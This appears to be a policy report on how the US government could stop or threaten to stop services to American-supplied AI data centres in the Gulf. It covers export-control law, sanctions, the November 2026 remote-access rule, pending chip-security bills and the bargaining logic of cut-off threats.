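Some Saudi sites may also have operators from third countries. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have a preliminary agreement with Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned Saudi campus. If the deal goes ahead, a Dutch company would be best placed to lock the machines, and the US government would have to influence it through export rules or its business in the United States.

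### Data embassies and the limits of a locked door

Governments have tried to settle in advance who may enter a building that holds another country's data. A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that runs under the laws of another, with the host's consent. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments have data centres in the country under their own laws. The UAE has explored keeping its own data abroad in case of war.

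Applied to C, such a treaty could forbid the host to enter the site, seize the machines or demand the data. That would make a raid a clear breach and might deter one. But the host would still control the police and the power lines, and a site drawing 100 megawatts needs a constant supply of the host's electricity. The host also has to accept machines it can't inspect. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that this is "a big ask of a country".

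An outside attack can shut off the service against the wishes of both the host and the operator. The Iranian drone strikes of 1 March 2026 damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain as well as the two in the UAE. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July. Amazon held every credential but could not recover data that existed only in a ruined zone. It could move customers with backups to its data centres elsewhere, but a company with a single site, like A's owner, would not have that option.

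### Exporting the whole package

The US government is also trying to sell foreign buyers a package of American services along with the chips, which could give a supplier more to withdraw later. President Trump ordered the programme in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025. Consortia of companies offer a "full stack" of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

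On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Only 19 companies lead them, because some lead several, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Selected consortia get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, as Stan (2026) describes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, but selection does not award them a contract.

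The packages could make buyers dependent on their suppliers in very different ways. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud architecture, so a foreign ministry using it would lose the service if Salesforce closed the ministry's account. A package that left the buyer with its own servers and a downloaded model would give the supplier much less to withdraw. The government's "full stack" label does not distinguish between the two.

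The programme also opened a second route on 30 November, for consortia formed around a particular deal. According to the American AI Exports Program website, these consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This may suit buyers better, but a customer could use it to get American hardware while taking models and management from elsewhere.

Dean Ball, the order's main author, worries that the United States could help to build data centres abroad that end up running Chinese AI models. Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download and run on Nvidia's chips. An American company that sold the chips or built the data centre could not withdraw those models, but it could still stop the machines if it also operated the site.

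Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and should not back deals that companies would make anyway. A stricter programme could reserve its financing for sites where an American company remains the operator, or specify in the contract which models the site may run. That requirement would be hard to enforce at a site like A, where the local engineers could load a different model within hours, possibly without anyone outside the building knowing.

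## The legal power to stop services

US export law applies to an American accelerator for its whole working life, but it only partly covers the services that keep it running. The government can require a licence for a spare part because it is a product that crosses a border. But an engineer in Seattle who restarts a server in Riyadh may not be sending the customer anything that the law counts as an export.

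### Items and services

The EAR govern "items", which are goods, software and technology. Technology here means technical information, including instructions for installing or repairing a machine. An American item remains subject to the EAR wherever it is and whoever owns it. The EAR also cover some foreign-made items, including Nvidia's advanced chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes using American technology. If an Emirati company sold used accelerators to another company in the Emirates in 2029, the sale could still need an American licence. The EAR call this a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change in the user or use of an item within a foreign country.

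BIS first advised in 2009 that the service of providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. It reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

An update counts as an export of software, and a replacement accelerator as an export of goods. A repair manual counts as technology unless it is already public. Managing a cluster from abroad is mostly a service, although the operator may also export software when it installs a new version of the control plane.

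Much routine support needs no individual licence. One exception in the EAR covers software updates that only correct errors, if the customer received the original software lawfully. Another covers one-for-one replacement of parts in lawfully exported equipment. To stop this support, the government has to remove the exceptions for a particular customer, which several of its legal tools do.

### Licence conditions

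BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, so the best time to secure some control over later services is before the chips ship. For example, it could require an American company to keep the administrator credentials or the buyer to accept inspections. The licence holder must follow the conditions and pass them on to the other parties they affect.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began deciding applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would deny them. The new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), by Baker McKenzie, says exporters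 must certify that American customers have sufficient supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and provide for customer checks and safeguards on remote access. These conditions restrict who may use the chips, but do not give American suppliers a way to disable the chips after delivery.

BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Doing so blocks shipments that have not left, but chips already delivered under a valid licence remain lawful to own and use. The Emirati agencies and companies that gained licence-free access in July 2026 have no individual licence for BIS to revoke, so any conditions on them must come from the regulation itself or a separate agreement.

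### General Prohibition Ten and denial orders

If a licence condition is broken, the buyer can lose its services under General Prohibition Ten. This part of the EAR forbids anyone, American or foreign, to sell, use, finance, store, transport "or otherwise service" an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The prohibition covers updates and repairs, and almost certainly cloud management, since an operator uses and services the machines.

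BIS used this power against Russian airlines. In March 2022 it published a list of 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of the new export rules, and warned that refuelling, maintaining or repairing them anywhere in the world could be a further violation. Mechanics abroad who had read the list could no longer claim ignorance. BIS could easily publish a similar list of accelerator serial numbers, but a cluster stays in one place, so its operator seldom needs help from unfamiliar companies.

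General Prohibition Ten applies only when there is a violation. If a company in the host country bought its chips lawfully and uses them as agreed, the prohibition does not affect its suppliers, however bad the country's relations with Washington become.

A denial order targets a person or company rather than particular machines. BIS can impose one as a penalty for violating export law. It can also issue a temporary order, without first hearing from the company, to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order normally lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

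The standard order bars everyone from supplying the denied company with items subject to the EAR. It also bars them from servicing any such items of US origin in the company's possession. The order defines servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. That definition would cover most of what a cloud operator does to keep a cluster working, but it may not cover an operator that only assigns jobs to working machines.

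The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE shows how severe a denial order can be. In April 2018 BIS activated an order against it for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement. ZTE could no longer buy the American chips and software used in its products, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow. But as a manufacturer, ZTE needed a constant supply of components, whereas a finished AI cluster can run for months without deliveries.

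### The Entity List

BIS can put a company on the Entity List if the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests, even without finding a violation. Suppliers must then obtain a licence before sending the company items subject to the EAR.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other companies, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will deny licences, but does not state that any diversion took place. One of the seven is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that the subsidiary diverted chips and plans to challenge the listing.

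Megaspeed may keep running the accelerators it already has. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* notes that the listing could make the company's data centres harder to maintain, particularly if it cannot get replacement equipment, but does not ban all business with it. An American company could still sell it services that involve no controlled goods, software or technology. The Entity List therefore works well for denying parts and non-public updates but poorly for stopping cloud management.

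The listing's effect also depends on which foreign-made products it covers. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticised the lack of a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends a listing to more foreign goods made with American technology. McGuire thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. However, a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia and AMD chips wherever they are made. The gap probably matters more for less powerful chips and ordinary components, some of which data centres need for repairs.

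### Limits on Americans' work and emergency sanctions

Under section 744.6 of the EAR, US persons need a licence to support certain activities abroad, even if they send no American items. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes performing any contract or service that they know may help one of those activities, so it can cover updates, repair and cloud management.

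Congress limited this power to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS relied on the same section in October 2022, when it restricted Americans' work in advanced Chinese chip factories. In May 2025 it warned that American cloud companies might need a licence to help train an AI model for a Chinese company if they knew the model was meant for weapons or military intelligence. The military-intelligence provisions cover listed countries such as China, Russia and Iran, but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so BIS would have to write a new rule before it could use them to withdraw American engineers from a Gulf data centre.

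The president has a much broader power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, the president can prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of the resulting sanctions. If the office blocks a company's property, Americans generally may not provide the company with goods or services without permission.

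IEEPA can also support a ban on named services to a whole country. On 12 June 2024 the Treasury prohibited US persons from supplying two kinds of service to anyone in Russia:

- information technology (IT) consultancy and design;
- IT support and cloud services for business-management software and for design and manufacturing software.

The ban took effect three months later, on 12 September. For example, it covered a Moscow company's online accounting system and computer-aided design tools, but not every use of a rented server. It also exempted Russian companies owned or controlled by Americans. The Treasury chose these limits, and IEEPA would allow a wider ban that also covered managing AI clusters.

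The table compares the tools.

| Tool | Who must comply | Updates | Repair and parts | Cloud management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Licence holder and parties who accept them | If the licence mentions them | If the licence mentions them | If the licence mentions it |
| General Prohibition Ten | Anyone who knows of the violation | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Denial order | Anyone dealing with the denied company | Yes, if not published | Yes | Mostly |
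| Entity List | Anyone supplying items subject to the EAR | Yes, if not published | Parts and non-public instructions | Mostly not |
| US-person rules | US persons | For certain military and weapons uses | For certain military and weapons uses | For certain military and weapons uses |
| IEEPA sanctions | US persons, and some foreigners who deal with them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only IEEPA lets the US government order an American operator to stop managing a law-abiding foreign customer's cluster for reasons unrelated to weapons or foreign armed forces. The other tools require a violation, a suitable condition or a controlled item. To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency and, in a dispute with a friendly host country, treat that partner much like an adversary.

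### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently tried to bring some cloud services under export law, at first indirectly. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The rule warned cloud companies that training such a model for a foreign customer might make them accomplices to an unlicensed export of the weights. Under one of the rule's exceptions, chip buyers also had to promise not to rent out the chips, without permission, to train such models for companies based outside a list of favoured countries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

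The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it in a new interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

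The rule covers data centres outside the United States that provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries Group D:5, and they include China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

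A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The smallest number of H100s that exceeds the threshold is 758:

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

That is 95 servers with eight accelerators each. The National Law Review (2026) made similar estimates for newer chips.

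| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is low for a modern data centre. If A's 35,000 accelerators were B200s, A would cross the threshold by renting less than 1 percent of them to Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule, by comparison, would have let one customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

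Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites that operate as one system, because BIS adds up the capacity of such "linked data centers". But a Chinese developer could apparently rent 300 B200s at each of ten unconnected sites, or 3,000 in all, if none of the sites had other customers from D:5 countries. The developer would struggle to use those chips together to train one large model.

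### A change of use counts as a transfer

Shipping restrictions alone would not affect chips already in place, so BIS also treats a change of use as a transfer (in-country) that needs a licence. If a Thai data centre bought its chips for local customers and later began renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer would need a licence. WilmerHale notes that this requirement can apply to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators are not exempt.

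The export rules do not require a licence if the data centre provides such customers with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the arrangement is reported to BIS. Otherwise, BIS reviews licence applications case by case and could stop the service by refusing one, even if the data centre and its operator are both foreign.

The rule also makes suppliers investigate their customers' customers. A chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers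 must also warn buyers that a later change to a prohibited use needs authorisation. These checks could affect spare accelerators as well as new clusters, because a replacement chip is another export.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese or other covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty is therefore the loss of later purchases, and the provision does not shut down existing machines. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

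BIS also reinterpreted an older restriction. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another covered country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered chips sent to third countries if such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to disclose their violations voluntarily.

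This interpretation could affect services more than the new threshold does. If the original exports were illegal, General Prohibition Ten would bar anyone who knew about the violation from repairing, updating or operating the chips without permission. A data centre could lose support because of how it had used its chips since 2023, even if it dropped its Chinese customers now. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, and a company that had relied on the 2009 advice would have a good argument that nobody had warned it.

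### Five more countries need licences

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to pass chips on to prohibited users. Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

For an existing cluster, the main effect is on repairs and resale. A Malaysian operator may now need a licence to import replacement accelerators or buy used ones from a neighbouring operator, while an American cloud company in Malaysia can do both without one. The exemption therefore favours installations like C over those like A, and makes it easier for operators with an American parent company to expand in these countries.

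The National Law Review also points out that the rule covers only data centres abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia. An American data centre would be easier to supervise, but the rule doesn't require any supervision there.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS made these changes without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend export law to remote use of controlled technology but has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's earlier support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed the extra authority.

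The main legal question is whether renting out a chip is a use of the item or a separate service. BIS can argue that restricting rentals still controls only the item. The EAR already cover changes in how somebody uses exported goods, and a data centre that starts training models for a Chinese company has changed how it uses its chips. A data centre can reply that the customer never receives the chips, and that BIS told companies for more than a decade that providing computing capacity was not an export.

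BIS's argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already installed. Export law has long allowed BIS to refuse shipments of goods that will be used for a prohibited purpose. Installed chips stay in the same building with the same owner, and the alleged transfer is only that the owner accepts a new customer over the internet.

Courts may take a long time to decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the law or violated the Constitution. Many data centre operators will comply anyway, because they want more Nvidia chips and cannot risk losing their supplier during a lawsuit.

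### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon give BIS clearer powers. Eastland reported in Business Standard that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law. Congress had not released the final text by 5 December, and it may differ from earlier versions.

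U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the Senate, comes closest to a power to disable chips. It goes beyond location checks and would order the Commerce Department to study further security features within a year, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That phrase is broad enough to include slowing chips down or switching them off. The department could then require the features it considered appropriate within another two years.

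If that version became law at the end of 2026, a requirement to build disabling features into exported chips might come by late 2029. The requirement would not let the government disable chips already installed, although the bill also covers chips that change hands within a foreign country. The bill does not restrict repair or software updates. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even the location requirement could make the chips less secure.

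Lawmakers have since considered more flexible ways to comply. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would accept audits and signal-delay checks, as well as certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Certificates would suit B and C, where an American operator already holds the credentials, but not A.

The AI Overwatch Act mainly restricts sales to China and other countries of concern. Eastland reports that it would block chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an updated version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both describe restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access. If the final text gives the Commerce Department clear authority over such access, it will settle much of the dispute about the November rule for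 future arrangements, though not necessarily for those made before the law.

The Match Act is the only bill known to restrict maintenance, but it covers the tools that make chips. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China. Eastland reports that the revised version would instead require them to get US permission. Congress could write a similar rule for AI servers, but none of the reported provisions would restrict their maintenance.

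### Published software and foreign suppliers

The EAR do not cover most published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A company on the Entity List can therefore download an open-source framework that an American engineer has put on a public website. BIS would need some other law to stop this. Some published encryption software is still covered, but usually not if its source code is also public.

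Nvidia's drivers are a harder case. Anyone can download the standard versions for free, but the licence terms restrict how people may use and redistribute them, so a court might not consider them published in the legal sense. The signed firmware for Linux's open driver is easier to obtain lawfully, because it is in a public collection whose terms allow redistribution. The US government could ask Nvidia to put all its downloads behind a customer check, which would strengthen the legal case for controlling new versions but would not recover copies people already have.

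Some services connected with published software can still be restricted. If an American engineer visits a sanctioned company to install a free driver, the visit is a service, and IEEPA can forbid it. A denied company's staff could lawfully install the same driver themselves.

Foreign suppliers are harder to control. The EAR apply to a Dutch or Korean company when it handles American items, but not when it repairs a cooling pump with local parts. IEEPA sanctions mainly bind US persons. The US government can threaten to sanction foreigners who help a blocked company, and many will withdraw to protect their business in the United States. A supplier with no such business has less to lose. The November rule applies directly to foreign cloud operators, but only if they rent enough advanced chips to companies from the covered countries.

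The rule's focus on customers from China and other embargoed countries leaves a large gap in any plan to control a host. It gives Washington a reason to stop a Saudi data centre from serving a Chinese developer, but not from serving a Saudi ministry, even if the ministry has broken a political promise to the United States. To act against the ministry, Washington would have to use another tool or write a new rule.

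### Contracts and host-country courts

A supplier told by its government to stop a service also needs a legal right to stop performing its contract. Large cloud companies often reserve the right to suspend a customer when the law requires it. An official request without legal force may not meet that condition, and a customer that is cut off could claim damages. Suppliers therefore have a reason to want a formal order, even when they are willing to cooperate.

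The governing law of the contract can matter too. English courts, for example, may excuse a company from a contractual duty that it must perform in a place where doing so is illegal. An operator managing B from Virginia could use that argument if the United States banned the service. A foreign subsidiary whose engineers worked entirely inside the host country would find the argument harder to make, because the work would still be legal there.

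Host countries can also forbid companies to comply with foreign orders to stop services. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue companies that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A Gulf government could pass a similar law for AI services, or require operators to give a local trustee a copy of the administrator credentials.

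A court in the host country can seize a supplier's local assets and punish its local staff, but it cannot force an engineer in the United States to restore a service. Nayara's suit against Microsoft in Delhi did not settle how far an Indian court could go, because Microsoft restored the services first. The American operator may have to choose between penalties in two countries. Its executives will probably obey the US government, because an individual who violates US export law or IEEPA sanctions can face up to 20 years in prison.

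### The law at A, B and C

Washington might want to stop clusters in a host country that has broken no export rule. At A, BIS could then put the owner on the Entity List and block replacement accelerators, non-public software and technical help. The president could also block the owner's property under IEEPA, which would remove its American customers, staff and suppliers. Both measures could take effect within days, but A's engineers could keep running the machines without breaking their own country's law, and Washington's authority over the suppliers would give it very little means of stopping them.

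B shows most clearly why the choice of law matters. An Entity List entry for the owner would stop deliveries but might let the American operator continue services that involved no controlled software or technology. A sanctions order under IEEPA could require the operator to stop all services. The operator could then lock the machines before the owner's engineers arrived, and the order would probably protect it better than a private request from the White House.

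B's owner might not break American export law by taking over the machines, because it already owned the accelerators and might use them for the same work. The US government could make such a takeover a violation by requiring American management as a condition of the original export. General Prohibition Ten would then forbid anyone who knew of the violation from servicing the chips. Without that condition, a Dutch or Indian company could lawfully help the owner rebuild the control plane until the US government imposed further restrictions.

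At C, Washington can give orders to a company that both owns and runs the accelerators. It could use IEEPA to make that company stop serving the host government while letting it continue to serve customers elsewhere. Washington has no direct authority over the landlord, but the company can lock its servers without the landlord's permission.

A seizure of C would usually count as an unlicensed transfer to a new user, which would trigger General Prohibition Ten. This is fairly clear in Saudi Arabia. The UAE is an exception because the July 2026 rule lets its government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. An agency that seized C's accelerators might break many other laws without breaking the licence requirement. BIS would then have to withdraw the exemption or find another violation before it could forbid foreign companies to repair the machines.

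## When the threat of withdrawal gives leverage

A government that can lawfully stop a service may achieve more by threatening to stop it than by stopping it. Leverage is the power to change a host country's choices through such a threat. If the threat works, the host country complies and the service continues, so all the accelerators keep running.

Leverage and the power to stop the machines can each exist without the other. At C, the American company can lock 35,000 accelerators within minutes. But if most of the company's customers are in other countries, the host would lose little more than rent and electricity sales, so the threat is unlikely to change the host's foreign policy. A's accelerators would keep running whatever Washington did, yet A's owner might still drop a Chinese partner to stay eligible for its next order of chips. A secret off-switch would give no leverage, because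 a host cannot respond to a threat it doesn't know about.

### A condition for a threat to work

A host that compares costs and benefits will give way if

*p* × *v* × *t* > *b*

where:

- *p* is the chance, in the host's view, that defiance will lead to a cut-off;
- *v* is what the host loses in each month without the service;
- *t* is the substitution time in months;
- *b* is what the host gains by defying the exporter.

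Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5, *v* is $100 million a month and *b* is $300 million. If the host can replace the service in two months, its expected loss is 0.5 × $100 million × 2 = $100 million, which is less than *b*, so it defies the threat. If replacement takes 12 months, the expected loss is $600 million and the host complies. With these numbers, the threat works only if replacement takes more than six months.

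A monthly loss of $100 million is plausible for a site that the host's own company owns. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a 100-megawatt data centre with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The net loss would be smaller because an idle site saves some running costs and some customers may return later. At C, most of the revenue belongs to the American company. The gain from defiance is harder to estimate, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would value it far above anything a data centre could earn.

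Only the months when the machines stand idle should count towards *t*. A threat to withhold driver updates therefore usually fails, even if the host is certain of a cut-off. At B, the estimated loss after a takeover was 12 weeks of full computing, or about 2.8 months. Such a host would expect to lose about $280 million, slightly less than the $300 million it would gain by defying the threat. Expiring permits would make a much stronger threat, because nobody else could issue valid ones.

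### Giving way has to bring some safety

The condition assumes that a host that complies will keep its service. If Washington might cut it off anyway, the host has less reason to comply. A more accurate *p* is the chance of a cut-off after defiance minus the chance of one after compliance. If these chances are 50 percent and 30 percent, *p* is 0.2. With a 12-month substitution time, the host's expected loss from defiance is then $240 million, less than the $300 million it gains, so it defies a threat that would have worked if compliance guaranteed continued service.

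The order against Anthropic in June 2026 probably raised both the chance that a country would lose access if it refused US demands and the chance that it would lose access even if it complied. The order showed that Washington would act quickly. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) reports that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond. But the order covered all foreign nationals, whatever their governments had done. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. An ally that had done everything Washington asked lost access at the same time as everyone else, so it had no reason to think that cooperation would protect it next time.

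### What a cut-off costs the exporter

A host will also ask whether the exporter can afford to carry out its threat. If Washington made C's American operator shut the whole site, the operator could lose nearly $200 million in revenue a month. At B, the American company would lose only its management fees, while the local owner would lose the use of the chips. A threat against B is therefore more believable, even though Washington has more complete control at C.

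A cut-off can also harm customers the government never meant to affect, such as the Americans who lost access to Anthropic's models in June. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the company objecting to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Key thought the disruption was minimal, but only because the public model, Fable 5, had been available for only a few days. Shutting a site that banks and hospitals had used for two years would do far more damage. A cloud operator can target a cut-off much more precisely, by closing one ministry's account.

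The host can threaten the exporter in return. According to Just Security, if the Gulf states decided that Washington had broken a deal, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. American companies cannot easily take their investments home. Microsoft made the same point in 2025 to reassure European governments, saying that its data centres there "aren't on wheels" and were subject to local law.

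Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company more easily once that company has sunk capital into the country. They also think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's computing capacity could impose real costs if it could credibly take that share offline. According to the Middle East Institute, Gulf governments expect large-scale computing, together with energy, to give them new geo-economic leverage. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that American AI companies already rely on Gulf energy and capital.

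Under the recent agreement with Qatar, these counter-threats could grow quickly. If Washington stopped services to Qatar's national AI company, Qatar could close the American-operated data centres that the agreement also allows. The 200,000 chips planned for those centres would earn roughly $1 billion a month at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a 100-megawatt site. Each side would have a reason not to act first, and Washington's threat would be less believable in any dispute worth less than that revenue.

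Counter-threats, too, hurt the side that carries them out. A host that seized an American site would get locked machines and frighten other investors, and one that froze payments might lose its next delivery. Counter-threats are more useful for preventing a cut-off than for winning a long dispute.

### Refusing the next chips

Washington can also threaten to withhold future chips. Withholding them does no harm at first, but the harm grows as the installed accelerators fall behind newer models. The investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years.

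Suppose that a host-owned site is worth $100 million a month with up-to-date chips, and that the owner plans to replace a quarter of them each year. Suppose also that a chip kept past its replacement date produces half the value that a new one would. After a refusal lasting *T* years, up to four, the total loss in millions of dollars is

75 × *T*<sup>2</sup>

The table compares this with the one-off loss of about $280 million at B if the American operator withdrew and the owner took over.

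| Years since the dispute began | Total loss if the operator withdraws | Total loss if Washington refuses new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 million | $75 million |
| 2 | $280 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $280 million | $675 million |
| 4 | $280 million | $1,200 million |

On these invented figures, refusing chips becomes the more costly measure just before the end of the second year, so it would do little to stop a training job that finishes next month. A host might also hope that the dispute would end, or the American president would leave office, before the losses became serious.

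Refusing to approve more chips is a much more powerful threat than the table suggests when the host is still expanding. When Washington approved the first chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain, the company still wanted about 16 times that number in additional chips, so it had far more to lose from a refusal than from anything Washington could do to the machines it already had.

Refusing to sell more chips also hurts the exporter less, which makes the threat more believable. Nvidia can sell the chips to somebody else while demand exceeds supply, no existing customer loses a service, and the host gets no additional American property to hold. But Washington gave up part of this leverage in the UAE when it dropped the licence requirement for government agencies and G42, and it would have to restore that requirement before it could refuse them chips.

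G42 provides the best evidence that access to future technology can change a host's behaviour. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, the US government made it remove its Chinese hardware as a condition of the deal, according to CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. However, Lawfare reports that control of those stakes passed to a new investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, which makes the sale a more doubtful concession than the hardware removal. G42 made both concessions to get something it did not yet have, so nobody needed to threaten its existing machines.

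Lawfare suggests that Washington ask for more in return for continued access to chips, for example that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. The UAE's online platform for government services, TAMM, relies on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. Switching would still leave these governments dependent on a foreign operator, but Washington would gain a service it could withdraw.

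### Whether American management ties a host down

People who favour building American-run infrastructure abroad expect daily dependence to produce lasting influence. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares American-backed data centres in the Gulf to military bases. Local ministries build their services on American platforms, and local researchers learn American tools. The operator controls access to models, the location of data and administrator privileges, and can audit or revoke each of them. The article argues that, over time, these arrangements give Washington "real veto power" when a partner crosses a security line.

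It also proposes contract clauses called snapbacks. If a restricted supplier or person gained access to a site, the site's computing quota would fall automatically, then rise again after auditors confirmed that the problem was fixed. This would make a threat more effective. The host would expect the cut because no politician had to order it, and would know how to get the service back. A partial cut would also cost the American operator less than closing the site. The quota is easy to enforce at B and C, but at A an American supplier could only reduce the next delivery.

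Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants the "entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET warns that without sustained leverage and good governance, the Gulf projects could spread American AI "in name only", with American equipment used for purposes that harm American interests.

Sceptics expect bargaining power to move towards the host as the chips arrive. The host needs Washington's permission before delivery, but afterwards it has the chips on its territory and American companies have money tied up there. CFR warns that authoritarian governments could then co-opt the chips. Scholars of foreign investment noticed the same pattern in oil and mining and named it the obsolescing bargain. A government offers generous terms to attract a foreign company, then demands terms better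 for itself after the company has dug the mine.

The comparison with a mine works well for the first few years of a data centre. It becomes less accurate after that, because a mine can produce for decades but the host of a data centre has to replace its accelerators. The host has to return to American suppliers for each new generation of chips, which restores some of Washington's bargaining power as long as no other country sells anything comparable.

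### Buyers who can see the switch

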